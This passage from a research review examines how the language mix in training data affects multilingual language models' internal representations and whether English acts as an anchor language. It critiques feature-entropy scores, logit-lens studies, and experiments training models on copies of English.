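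Harrasse and colleagues trained the transcoders on equal amounts of text in each language, so that English would not have more features just because it was more common. They stopped training once a transcoder explained more than 70% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the analysis misses anything in the unexplained variance.

To find out how multilingual a feature is, they ran 600,000 short sequences through the model, with the same number in each language. Let A_l(f) be the number of sequences in language l that activate feature f at least once. Dividing by the total for all five languages gives the fraction of the feature's activity that falls in language l:

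p_l(f) = A_l(f) ÷ Σ A_k(f), summed over all five languages k.

The multilingual score is the entropy of these fractions, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H(f) = −(1/ln 5) Σ p_l(f) ln p_l(f).

A feature scores 0 if it is active only in Arabic text, 0.43 if it is active equally often in English and French but never in the other three languages, and 1 if it is active equally often in all five. The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, weighting each feature by how often it is active. They also calculated scores from the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly, which gave lower scores but a similar curve.

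In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the first layers, rose toward the middle and fell again near the output. This happened in all four mixes, including the one where Arabic, Chinese, French and German each made up only 2.5% of the training data. Meta's finished model Llama-3.2-1B, which the researchers included for comparison, showed the same pattern. In the 4-layer story models, all layers had similar scores. The researchers suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size, but the story models were also trained on simpler text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

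The paper concludes that a shared space is a basic property of the architecture and doesn't depend on a dominant language, but allows that a model trained mostly on English may still lean toward English. The claim that a shared space doesn't depend on a dominant language is well supported if "shared" means that features are active in several languages. The evidence doesn't show that the space is a property of the architecture, because the 4-layer models have broadly the same architecture and lack the pattern.

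### Why a symmetric score can't identify an anchor

Suppose a feature has 60% of its activity in English text and 10% in each of the other languages. Its score is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ÷ ln 5 = 1.23 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.76.

If Arabic had the 60% and English had 10%, the score would still be 0.76, because entropy depends only on how evenly the activity is spread across the languages. A model whose middle-layer features all lean toward English can therefore have exactly the same curve as one whose features all lean toward Arabic, or one whose features each lean toward a different language.

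A more basic problem is that the score measures how evenly a feature is active across languages, not how close it lies to each language's words. A feature for flowers might be active equally often in all five languages and score 1, yet the vector it adds to the hidden state could still lie closer to the English word "flower" than to the Chinese 花. The logit lens would then show English in a model with a perfectly multilingual score. The score therefore bears on the first claim of the semantic hub hypothesis, that languages share representations, but not on the second, that one language's words anchor them.

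For the same reason, the similar curves in the four mixes are not evidence that the share of English has no effect on its dominance. English might go from marginal to completely dominant between the 20% and 90% mixes without changing the curve.

With a small change, the score could also show whether features favor English. For each middle layer, one could average the English fraction, p_English(f), over all the features. Since the test text is balanced, an average of 0.2 would mean no preference, and an average that rose from mix to mix would mean that features increasingly favored English text. This would still measure activity. To measure how close features are to a language's words, one could multiply each feature's output vector by the unembedding matrix and count which language's tokens score highest. Harrasse and colleagues did this with features that changed when they fine-tuned a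 model on a single language, but they don't report the same comparison across the four mixes.

The simplest test would be to apply the logit lens to the models' hidden states. The researchers have released the models, so this needs no new training. The 50% and 70% English mixes fall in the gap between Jais and Swallow, where there was no finished model to test. The invented formula that fitted the finished models would give English scores of 0.08, 0.25, 0.43 and 0.75 for the mixes with 20, 50, 70 and 90% English. A threshold would instead produce one large jump between neighboring mixes. Four mixes would locate the threshold only roughly, and ruling out chance would take several training runs per mix.

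### Signs of English in the features and circuits

Part of the same study does seem to measure how much the other languages converge on English. The researchers collected each model's language-specific features and calculated what fraction of the other languages' features also belonged to English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the 20% mix to 84% in the 90% mix. In the 20% mix, the languages other than English overlapped more with each other, at about 89%, but this gap nearly closed in the 90% mix. The researchers interpret the trend as convergence on English, driven by the training data.

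The overlap rises by 7 points while the share of English rises by 70, which would be a shallow dose-response curve, but the results don't fit the published definition of a language-specific feature. A feature counts as French-specific if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. Because the fractions for all languages add up to 1, a feature can be both French-specific and English-specific only if exactly half of its sequences are French and half are English. The overlap between any two languages should therefore be close to zero, not 77%.

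The researchers may have used a different rule from the one they describe, and readers can't tell what the percentages measure without knowing that rule. Another reason for doubt is that in the 90% mix, Chinese and Arabic had an overlap of 86.6%, while French and German, which are more closely related and share a script, had 78.1%.

To build a circuit for a given prompt, Harrasse and colleagues calculated how strongly each active feature contributes to the predicted word, either directly or through later features. They kept the features responsible for most of the effect and grouped those with similar functions by hand. To check a group, they strengthened or weakened it and looked at how the prediction changed.

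The 90% model used groups of multilingual features in its middle layers in all five languages for prompts such as "I prefer drinking tea to drinking". The 20% model did the same for a sentence listing the four seasons. But when the next word was a preposition, as in "It was a piece" or the French "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), the models relied mainly on features specific to the language of the prompt. This agrees with what Schut and colleagues found for function words in much larger models.

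In some examples, the 90% model had no group of English features in its late layers, which the researchers take as a sign that the model doesn't always rely on English for meaning. This is weak evidence about the latent language. In Llama-2, the traces of English are strongest before the last layers, so their absence at the end would be expected even in a model that passes through English.

The mix had its clearest effect on the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is". In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic version didn't activate a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages used, and the model didn't give the right answer. When the researchers added the group's vectors to the hidden state, the model answered correctly. In the model trained on 50% English, which saw about 0.44 billion Arabic tokens instead of 0.09 billion, the Arabic prompt activated the group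 without this intervention.

OLMo-2 may have seen too little text in other languages to merge them with English. The Arabic example shows something similar under controlled conditions, but it is a single prompt. English also fell from 90% to 50% between the two mixes, so the example doesn't show whether the amount of Arabic or the share of English made the difference.

Even in the 20% mix, where the languages had equal shares, the groups of features that produce the right answer were more active for English prompts than for others. The researchers attribute much of this to the tokenizer, because the connection between a word and the relevant features was weaker in languages whose words it splits more often (r = −0.82). Text quality may also differ, since the English presumably comes from OpenWebText and the rest from FineWeb2, a collection of non-English web pages. Giving English the same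 share as the other languages may therefore not bring it to parity with them, even in a controlled experiment.

### Matching the amount of English or the total

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) come closer to separating a language's share of the training data from its amount, although they study how a second language changes a model's English, not which language dominates its intermediate layers. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same architecture and tokenizer. Some learned only English, and the rest learned English and one of Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Bilingual training alternated equal blocks of the two languages, so English made up either 100% or 50% of each model's training data.

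The researchers tested whether English concepts occupy the same positions in the two kinds of model. They wrote 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. A concept's position on a contrast is how far its vector extends in the direction from one end to the other. A wedding dress, for example, might lie closer to white in an English-only model than in one that also learned Chinese.

Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other concepts:

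D = average of |position in model A − position in model B| over all concepts.

Models that differ only in their random starting values also disagree. Subtracting the average disagreement between pairs of English-only models leaves the excess that might be due to the second language. The table gives the median excess over the eight languages. The last column divides it by the disagreement between English-only models, which was 2.26 after 1,500 training steps and 3.20 after 3,000.

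| What the two models share | English tokens, English-only / bilingual | Total tokens, English-only / bilingual | Median excess | Relative to English-only pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and text of English | 49 / 49 million | 49 / 98 million | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different text | 49 / 49 million | 49 / 98 million | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, overlapping English text | 98 / 49 million | 98 / 98 million | 0.53 | 17% |
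| Total training, different English text | 98 / 49 million | 98 / 98 million | 0.32 | 10% |

In every row, the share of English falls from 100% to 50%, but the excess is larger in the last two rows, where the bilingual model also sees half as much English. The amount of English therefore seems to matter as well as its share. The evidence is thin, because when the English texts are different, the relative excess is only 8% in one comparison and 10% in the other.

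The excess is also only about as large as the variation between training runs. With the amount of English matched, the disagreement between English-only models had a standard deviation of 0.18. The baseline disagreement comes from only three pairs of models. If it were too low, all eight languages would appear to have an effect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

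Each comparison also leaves one difference between the models uncontrolled. When the amount of English is the same, the bilingual model trains for twice as long. Longer training increased the disagreement even between English-only models, from 2.26 to 3.20, so it could account for some or all of the excess in the first two rows. Comparing an English-only model after 1,500 steps with another after 3,000 would show how much of the excess comes from longer training.

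If the effect is real, it counts against the simplest account of an anchor language, in which the model learns a space for English and then fits other languages into it. English concepts moved when a second language had an equal share of the training data, and they moved most in the middle layers, where languages overlap most. The same concept could move toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model learned alongside English. Physical words such as body parts moved at least as much as the concepts chosen for their cultural associations, so the change isn't limited to words whose associations differ between cultures.

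The measure does not test whether hidden states from Chinese text lie closest to English words. The results also do not show what happens when English makes up 90% of the data. Adding a second language with a 10% share might barely change English's dominance.

### Reading the latent language under two mixes

No published study appears to have trained models from scratch on several ratios of natural languages and then identified their latent language with a logit lens. The closest is *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026), which continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 on two data mixes to add ten languages used in Southeast Asia, including Chinese. It then compared the two versions with the logit lens.

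Both versions of the 7-billion-parameter model started from the same checkpoint, which had been trained on 4 trillion tokens of mostly English text, and each was trained on another 34.7 billion tokens. A quarter of these came from OLMo-2's English training data, to keep the model from forgetting it. In the "multilingual" version, the other three quarters were ordinary text in the ten new languages. In the "parallel" version, they were English sentences paired with their translations, with 17.2 billion tokens in the new languages and 8.8 billion in English.

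The shares of English in the added data follow from these counts:

Parallel: (8.8 + 8.7) ÷ 34.7 ≈ 50%

Multilingual: 8.7 ÷ 34.7 ≈ 25%.

The amount of Chinese was similar, at 2.5 billion tokens in the parallel version and probably between 2.6 and 3.2 billion in the multilingual one, depending on how the researchers made up for languages with little text, such as Burmese. The share of English doubled while the share of Chinese stayed almost constant, which is close to what is needed to separate the two.

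Nguyen and colleagues gave both versions the Chinese cloze task at successive points during continued pretraining. Below layer 20 of 32, neither Chinese nor English words had meaningful probability. Around layer 24, English clearly dominated in both versions throughout training. The versions differed mainly near the output. At layer 30, Chinese overtook English early and abruptly in the multilingual version, but only late in training in the parallel one. English was also generally more probable in the parallel version, especially in layers 30 and 31.

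The difference is in the direction that the proportional hypothesis predicts, but it is weak support for two reasons. First, it is largest in the last layers, where the model selects its output language, while English dominated the earlier layers under both mixes. Second, besides its different share of English, the parallel version's training data repeatedly placed English sentences next to their translations, which could by itself strengthen the link between a Chinese word and its English equivalent.

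The researchers trained a third model that could separate these explanations. Its training data kept the English sentences and layout of the parallel data but replaced the translations with unrelated text in the same languages, so its share of English should also be about 50%. They report only its test scores, which fell sharply for translation, from 31.1 to 22.0 out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English. If the logit lens showed as much English in this model as in the parallel version, the share of English would be the more likely cause. If it showed only as much as in the multilingual version, the more likely cause would be the pairing of translations.

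If the first 4 trillion tokens were all English, English makes up 99.6% of one version's total training data and 99.4% of the other's. Chinese still overtook English in the last layers of both, which suggests, as the Swallow results did, that late training can change a model's output layers out of proportion to its share of the data. The persistence of English at layer 24 suggests that the intermediate layers change less easily. It also confirms that OLMo-2 is an exception only on the Gaussian-mixture probe, since the logit lens finds plenty of English in these two models, which descend from OLMo-2.

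### Whether the order matters when the shares are equal

In continued pretraining, a language's share of the data is confounded with the order in which the model learns languages. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models on one of 15 first languages, introduced English after 0, 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 steps, and continued with both languages from then on. If the mixed batches were half English, the overall share of English was 50, 37.5, 25 or 12.5%, respectively.

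The researchers tested how the first language affected the models' English grammar by checking whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentence in a pair. Negative transfer is the fraction of pairs that an English-only model gets right and the bilingual model gets wrong. When training included English from the start, negative transfer correlated only weakly with how much the first language's syntax differs from that of English (rank correlation of magnitude 0.37, not statistically significant). When English was introduced last, the correlation was 0.74 and significant. The first language thus affected English more systematically when training included more of it, and earlier.

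Issam and colleagues then repeated two of the unequal mixes with the same shares, but with both languages present from the beginning. They measured how much the model's judgment changed when a translation into the first language came before the English sentence. The translation had less effect in these models than in those that had learned the first language first, and the harmful effects shrank the most. The language a model learns first therefore has more influence than its share alone would give it.

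The result may help explain why English remains strong in Swallow and in the two versions of OLMo-2, all of which learned English first. The evidence is indirect because it concerns grammar rather than the latent language. The researchers used a logit lens to compare the probabilities of two English sentences at each layer, a comparison that can't show whether another language is closer to the hidden state.

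### Larger sets of runs without a language probe

Other researchers have varied the mix more thoroughly but measured only the models' performance. Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) come closest to the design needed here in *Language Exposure Matters*. They trained models of about 110 million parameters on 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia, repeated ten times. Each language in turn made up 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the data, with the rest split equally between the other two, and one further model was trained on equal thirds. Earlier work by Schäfer and colleagues (2024) addresses a similar question mainly with artificial copies of languages, but also includes runs on English and French.

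Because English, Dutch and Chinese each have the largest share in a different model, comparing these models could show whether the latent language is the one with the largest share or whether English has some advantage of its own. The comparison could also test the relatedness hypothesis. For example, in a model trained on 90% Chinese, Dutch text might still produce traces of English, even though Dutch and English have equal shares.

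A language's share of the training data had a moderate effect on how well a model handled that language. Across all the runs, including some that began with the main language alone, share accounted for about half of the variation in a language's scores on tests without further training (R² between 0.50 and 0.52). A model trained on 60% Dutch had the best average over the three languages, at 46.67, against 46.23 for the balanced mix. Hwang and colleagues caution that such small differences are only descriptive because there was only one run per setting.

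They also trained a new tokenizer for each mix, so that its vocabulary would match the data. In a study of latent language, this would bring back the problem that Harrasse and colleagues avoided. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) varies the tokenizer deliberately, comparing 39 models trained on one or two languages under four tokenizer conditions, which range from a vocabulary spread over 419 languages to one made for a single pair. It concludes that tokenization affects cross-lingual representations, which is a reason to hold the tokenizer constant.

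The largest experiment on share versus amount of data is *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025), with more than 300 runs on two, three or five languages and between 5 and 100 billion tokens, though other mixture runs use larger models, such as those with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). For each language, *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* compares the actual share with an effective share, which takes account of what the model learns about that language from the others. The benefit from other languages shrank as a language's own share grew, and also as the total number of tokens grew, even at the same share.

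A language with 5% of the data thus depends less on the other languages in a run of 100 billion tokens than in one of 5 billion. If English dominates a language's hidden states because the model has learned too little of that language to do without English, this dominance should also weaken with more training tokens. That would fit the weak dominance of English in Apertus, which was trained on several times as many tokens as Llama-2. But transfer can affect performance without English words appearing in the intermediate layers, and none of these 300 runs tested whether they appear there.

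## Training runs on copies of one language

Real languages differ in grammar, vocabulary and available text, even when researchers control the language mix exactly. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, removed these differences by training small models on two copies of English. Because the copies are the same language whatever share of the data each receives, any change in how the model represents them under another mix must come from the shares, the amounts of text or chance.

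The main finding was that the copies helped each other only when one was much more common than the other, and that the model's representations of the two then became more similar. This early result came from models of at most about 300 million parameters. Later researchers have trained much larger models on copies of English, but only with equal shares of each copy.

### How the copies work

The original tokenizer has about 16,000 tokens. To clone English, the researchers add a second version of every token, so "flower" has one number in the first copy and another in the second. The two versions start with unrelated random vectors, and nothing in the input marks them as equivalent. They then assign each training sequence to one copy at random, with probabilities set by the chosen mix, and encode the whole sequence in that copy's tokens.

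Texts are assigned to the two copies at random, so both have the same grammar, topics and word frequencies. Every word also splits into the same number of tokens in each copy. Most of the models have the GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. Schäfer and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs.

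### What a token of the other copy is worth

The researchers measured performance by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. They then defined

token efficiency = E ÷ t.

Here t is the number of tokens of a language in the bilingual training data, and E is the number that a model trained on that language alone would need to reach the same perplexity. The estimate of E comes from a curve fitted to single-language models trained on different amounts of text.

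With a 90/10 split, the rarer copy supplies 120 million tokens, and the model reaches a perplexity of 32.8 on it. A model trained on 120 million tokens of English alone reaches 48.4, and one trained on 600 million reaches 25.3. According to the fitted curve, a model trained on English alone would need about 250 million tokens to reach 32.8, so the token efficiency of the rarer copy is 250 ÷ 120 ≈ 2.08.

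With a 50/50 split, the efficiency was only 0.89. Training on each copy's 600 million tokens was as effective as training on about 534 million tokens of that copy alone, so the model would have predicted each copy slightly better without the other.

These efficiencies have different ceilings. If the model treated the copies as one language, it would benefit from all 1.2 billion tokens in both, and the efficiency would be 2 in the balanced mix but 10 for the rarer copy in the 90/10 mix. A fairer comparison is the value of one token from the other copies:

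v = (E − t) ÷ (number of tokens in all the other copies).

Perfect sharing gives v = 1, and a negative v means the copies interfere with each other. For the rarer copy in the 90/10 mix, v = (250 − 120) ÷ 1,080 ≈ 0.12. The table gives v for the published results, including runs with ten copies.

| Mix | Copy | Its tokens (millions) | Perplexity | Token efficiency | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | either | 600 | 26.1 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
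| 90/10 | common | 1,080 | 22.5 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 90/10 | rarer | 120 | 32.8 | 2.08 | 0.12 |
| Ten equal copies | any | 120 | about 35.6 | about 1.7 | 0.08 |
| One at 50%, nine at 5.6% | common | 600 | 24.6 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| One at 50%, nine at 5.6% | rarer | 67 | 33.4 | 3.56 | 0.15 |

Training on each copy improved the model's predictions on the others when there were ten equal copies, but not when there were two. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a small model doesn't have enough capacity to learn ten languages separately and has to reuse its circuits. When one of the ten copies made up half of the training data, the model predicted the other nine better than it had with equal shares, even though each of them had little more than half as much text.

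The benefit also appeared in language-understanding tests. After the researchers fine-tuned the bilingual models only on the common copy, the models pretrained on more unequal mixes did better on the same tests in the rarer copy. Still, a v of 0.12 or 0.15 is far below 1, so the models missed most of what they could have gained from the other copy, even though the two copies had identical grammar and meaning.

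### A slope or a step

Schäfer and colleagues varied the split and plotted the results, which gives a dose-response relationship. Token efficiency is a poor measure for judging its shape, because the definition of v implies

token efficiency = 1 + v × (tokens in the other copies ÷ tokens in this copy).

If v were 0.12 in every mix, the efficiency would be 1.12 for a copy with half the data, 1.48 at 20%, 2.08 at 10% and 3.28 at 5%. The curve would bend sharply upward even though each token's value stayed the same. In the actual runs, v changed from −0.11 to 0.12, so the effect of imbalance is not just a product of this arithmetic.

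The similarity of the token vectors is a better guide. With equal shares, the two versions of a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, little more than random pairs of words. The similarity rose to 0.28 in a highly unequal mix. The paper's main text gives this figure for the 90/10 split, but an appendix gives it for 95/5, so the value at 90/10 may be somewhat lower. The researchers say that similarity "steadily increases" with imbalance, which counts against a threshold for this kind of alignment. The two versions of a word became more similar for frequent words than for rare ones.

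They compared gradients and hidden states only for the 50/50 and 90/10 mixes, so those results can't show how the effect varies across the range of shares. A gradient is the direction in which a piece of text would change the model's weights during training. For the same text in both copies, the average cosine between the two gradients was 0.07 with the 50/50 mix and 0.53 with the 90/10 mix. Learning from one copy was therefore much more likely to improve the model's predictions for the other with the 90/10 mix.

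Hidden states for equivalent text also became more similar in every layer. The average over the 12 layers rose from 0.60 to 0.85, with the largest increases in layers 9 to 11. But layer 4 of the balanced model already had a similarity of 0.88, even though learning one copy did not help that model with the other. Since hidden states often cluster in a narrow cone, unrelated texts might score nearly as high. The researchers allowed for this with the token vectors by comparing them with random pairs, but they published no such baseline for the hidden states.

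Similarity did not increase with word2vec, which learns a vector for each word without any layers that process both copies of the language. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that alignment requires shared layers. If so, imbalance affects what those layers learn to reuse, and the token vectors become more similar as a result.

### Longer training and larger models

The longer runs help distinguish the effect of a copy's share from the effect of its number of tokens. When the researchers doubled the training data to 2.4 billion tokens, the rarer copy's efficiency in the 90/10 mix rose above 3, but efficiency in the balanced mix fell from 0.89 to 0.73. With three times the original data, efficiency in the balanced mix fell to 0.64.

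At 4.8 billion tokens, the model trained on the 90/10 mix predicted both copies better than the model trained on equal amounts of each. The rarer copy had only 480 million tokens, compared with 2.4 billion per copy in the balanced mix and 600 million per copy in the first balanced run, which showed no benefit. The rarer copy's token count alone can't explain these results.

Imbalance also helped more in both a 303-million-parameter model and an 11-million-parameter model than in the standard one. The largest model again did better on both copies with the 90/10 split. The researchers attribute the small model's result to its limited capacity and the large model's to its better ability to generalize. Both explanations are plausible, but with a separate one for each direction, almost any effect of size would fit.

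### Later experiments with equal shares

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that the balanced mix also failed at a much larger scale. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on two equal copies of English and inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictitious company sells. Some facts appeared more often in one copy than in the other. The researchers then estimated v for facts, which is how much an exposure in one copy improved answers in the other, as a percentage of the improvement from an exposure in the same copy.

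The result was −2.6% for the smaller model and −1.5% for the larger one, both indistinguishable from zero. The model had learned each copy of the language separately. The token vectors of the two copies had a similar overall geometry, and a linear transformation could largely map one set onto the other, but the two versions of a word were not close together.

Gaber and colleagues did find a threshold, but for vocabulary overlap rather than data share. Facts transferred at 8.6% of the same-copy rate when the two versions of each word were forced to have 20% of their vectors' entries in common, and at 82.7% when they had 50% in common. A common vocabulary also helped in experiments on real languages. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), bilingual models whose two languages had no tokens in common transferred what they learned in English worse than every model with some overlap, for every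 language pair tested.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models on two to eight equal copies, for as many as 131 billion tokens. Models learned more slowly with more copies. This is compatible with the benefit that Schäfer and colleagues found with ten copies, because the two studies use different baselines. A 42-million-parameter model needed 5.0 times as much training with eight copies as with one to reach the same performance. Each copy supplied an eighth of the text, so the model needed 5/8 as many tokens from each copy as the single-copy model needed in total. That is a token efficiency of 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, close to the 1.7 for ten copies.

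Howe and Wingate also showed that a model can handle several copies without slowdown. When both versions of each word started with the same vector, the model learned as fast as one trained on a single copy. When the vectors started out unrelated, training did not reach this solution, even in a model with about a billion parameters. This fits the idea that imbalance makes the solution easier to reach, but neither of these later studies varied the shares, so the effect of a 90/10 split in a model of this size is still unknown.

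Two other experiments seem at first to contradict the benefit of imbalance. Cosma (2026), in *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, trained 700 models on two invented languages with the same grammar and meanings but different words. With more text in the rarer language, the models got better at producing words withheld from that language's training data. That language's share of the data had a stronger and more consistent effect than the similarity of the two languages' words.

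Cosma measured the model's overall performance, whereas token efficiency measures how much the model gained from each token. Schäfer and colleagues also found that more data improved overall performance, with the standard model's perplexity on the second copy falling from 32.8 at a 10% share to 26.1 at 50%. Cosma's experiment also didn't include an equal split, since the rarer language never had more than half as much text as the other.

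*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) is harder to reconcile with these results because it found less alignment when the data was imbalanced. In small models trained on synthetic facts in several languages, the language of a text explained more of the variation in the hidden states with imbalanced data than with balanced data. One difference is that the language of a text was a highly informative clue to its content in the imbalanced data. When copies are assigned at random, language gives no clue to content, so there is less benefit to keeping the copies apart. Real languages are less like random copies in this respect, because people write about different things in different languages.

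### When the total hides the mix

Schäfer and colleagues also changed the mix halfway through training. In one run, the first copy made up 90% of the data in the first half of training and 10% in the second half, so each copy still supplied half the tokens overall. The table compares this schedule with a constant 50/50 split. Each cell gives the perplexity on the first copy, then on the second.

| Total tokens | 50/50 throughout | 90/10, then 10/90 |
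|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 26.1 / 26.1 | 26.5 / 24.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 23.3 / 23.3 | 22.8 / 20.4 |
| 3.6 billion | 22.2 / 22.2 | 21.5 / 19.3 |

In the shortest run, the second copy improved while the first got slightly worse, perhaps because the second was common at the end of training. In the longer runs both improved, so recency can't be the whole explanation.

A more extreme schedule failed. It used only the first copy in the first half of training and only the second afterward. The model forgot the first copy, so its perplexity on that copy exceeded a billion. The second copy's 600 million tokens were only as effective as about 280 million. The researchers suggest that the learning rate, which fell throughout training, was too low by the time the second copy appeared.

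These three ways of training have the same overall share but very different results, so researchers also need to know the mix at each stage. Schäfer and colleagues measured only performance in the schedule runs and did not compare hidden states. As with Swallow, it is therefore unclear whether the overall share or the latest mix better predicts the latent language.

Experiments on real languages also show that the timing of each language's data matters. In *Commute Your Domains* (2025), a model trained on 90% English and 10% Russian did better in Russian when the researchers raised Russian's share late in training, with almost no loss in English. Hwang and colleagues compared training on a mix of English, Dutch and Chinese throughout with training on one language first and then on an equal mix of all three. For the same total shares, mixing throughout gave a higher average score in all 15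 comparisons. When English made up 80% of the data, starting with English alone lowered the Dutch score from 46.6 to 40.8.

### English and French

To see whether the results held for real languages, Schäfer and colleagues trained the same kind of model on English and French books. In some models the two languages had entirely separate vocabularies, as the copies did, while in others they shared a token for any word or fragment that occurred in both. The table shows the results for the second language (French or the second copy of English). The hidden-state column gives the average of the published similarities over the 12 layers.

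| Languages | Split | Token efficiency | Hidden-state similarity | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | 50/50 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Two copies of English | 90/10 | 2.08 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| English and French, separate vocabularies | 50/50 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| English and French, separate vocabularies | 90/10 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| English and French, merged vocabularies | 50/50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
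| English and French, merged vocabularies | 90/10 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

French was more token-efficient when it was rare, and so was English when the researchers reversed the split. But imbalance hardly changed the similarity of the hidden states or the gradients. With merged vocabularies, the gradients were even slightly less similar in the unequal mix.

The comparison is less exact than for copies, because a French translation has different words in a different order. The researchers paired the tokens of each translation to make their hidden states as similar as possible overall, which could inflate the measured similarities. When they applied the same procedure to copies of English, it slightly raised the balanced model's similarities in the last layers and had no notable effect on the 90/10 model. The pairing is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect of imbalance.

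The performance gain may not require aligned words. At a 90/10 split, there are nine English tokens for each French one, so even with merged vocabularies, an efficiency of 1.27 means that each English token was worth only 0.03 French tokens. A model can learn some skills from text in any language, such as recognizing that a name is likely to recur, and these could help with French without bringing French and English words closer together. Similarly, Gaber and colleagues found that in models trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, Arabic text slightly improved the smaller model's predictions of English, but facts hardly transferred between the languages. The transfer rate was 0.9% of the same-language rate in the smaller model and 5.9% in the larger one.

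Schäfer and colleagues suggest that their models were too small to learn much about meaning and relied on surface patterns, which copies share but English and French do not. If so, a larger model might align real languages more when the data is imbalanced. They found that French's efficiency nearly doubled in the larger model, but scale helped with balanced data too, so this does not show that imbalance matters more in larger models.

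The rarer copy of English had benefited more from longer training, but longer training brought French's efficiency in the 90/10 mix below 1 and closer to its value in the balanced mix. Across hundreds of runs, *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* likewise found that real languages helped each other less as the total amount of text grew. The schedule that helped the copies also failed to help English and French. With separate vocabularies, it lowered efficiency from 0.85 to 0.60 for English and from 0.82 to 0.66 for French.

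Later results on real languages give imbalance little further support. Of the 15 unequal mixes that Hwang and colleagues trained without stages, nine had a higher average score than the equal mix, which is close to the half that chance alone might produce. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports that a more balanced mix of South African languages generally did worse on two tasks than the natural mix, in which English and Afrikaans were prominent. The developers attribute this to the natural mix having more good text, so it isn't clear evidence for imbalance either.

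### Alignment does not identify the anchor

Cosine similarity, like the multilingual score, is symmetric, so it can't show whether the rarer copy's words moved toward the common copy's, as they would if the common copy were the anchor language, or the other way around. For the common copy to be the anchor, hidden states from text in the rarer copy would have to lie closer to the common copy's version of the next word than to the rarer copy's own.

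An invented two-dimensional example shows why the published similarities do not settle this. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is at 0° in the common copy and at 74° in the rarer copy, giving a cosine of 0.28. Suppose also that the hidden states for equivalent text in the two copies are 16° apart, a cosine of 0.96, as in the middle layers of the 90/10 model.

| Hidden state from the common copy's text | Hidden state from the rarer copy's text | Closest version of "flower" |
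|---|---|---|
| 10° | 26° | the common copy's, for both texts |
| 29° | 45° | each text's own |
| 48° | 64° | the rarer copy's, for both texts |

The similarities between the copies are identical in all three cases, but the common copy is the anchor only in the first. Evidence of English in Llama-2's intermediate layers comes from comparing hidden states with words. Schäfer and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

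Applying the logit lens to these models would test the effect of data share with unusually few confounds. Every token has exactly one counterpart, so there would be no translation errors, shared spellings or differences in word length. In the balanced mix, neither copy should lead consistently across repeated runs. If the more common copy's lead grew with its share, differences in grammar or script could not explain the result.

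Word frequency would still complicate the result. In a 90/10 mix, a token from the common copy is nine times as frequent as its counterpart. If an intermediate layer encoded the next word but not which copy the text used, a well-calibrated logit lens readout would give the common version 90% of the probability. This would match the simplest proportional hypothesis even if the hidden state represented nothing about the copies except how common each was. Comparing cosines as well as probabilities would reduce this problem, because a vector's length can raise a token's probability but doesn't affect its cosine.

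The models trained on 90/10 and then 10/90 would be especially useful to test because they see the same total amount of data from each copy. A consistent lead for the first copy, which is more common early in training, would suggest that early training determines the anchor. A lead for the second would suggest that recent training does.

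## Whether a related language takes the place of the largest one

English makes up the largest share of most models' training data, but many languages have a closer relative in that data. Ukrainian is much closer to Russian than to English, for example, and Galician is closer to Spanish and Portuguese. Under the relatedness hypothesis, hidden states from Ukrainian text should lean toward Russian words if the model was trained on enough Russian, even if it was trained on more English. Experiments on copies of one language can't test this, because every copy is equally close to every other.

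### Translating between four languages

The hypothesis comes from a translation experiment by Zhong and colleagues on models they also tested with the cloze task. The prompts followed the format used by Wendler and colleagues. The source and target languages were each English, French, Chinese or Japanese, giving 16 combinations, including four in which the model only had to repeat the word. From the 15th layer onward, the researchers used the logit lens to measure the probability of the answer in English, in the model's specialized language, and in the source and target languages.

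Most of their analysis concerns two Japanese models, Swallow and LLM-jp-3. They ordered the source and target languages from English through French and Chinese to Japanese. With the source fixed, the Japanese answer became more probable in the later intermediate layers as the target got closer to Japanese. With the target fixed, it became more probable in the earlier intermediate layers as the source got closer to Japanese.

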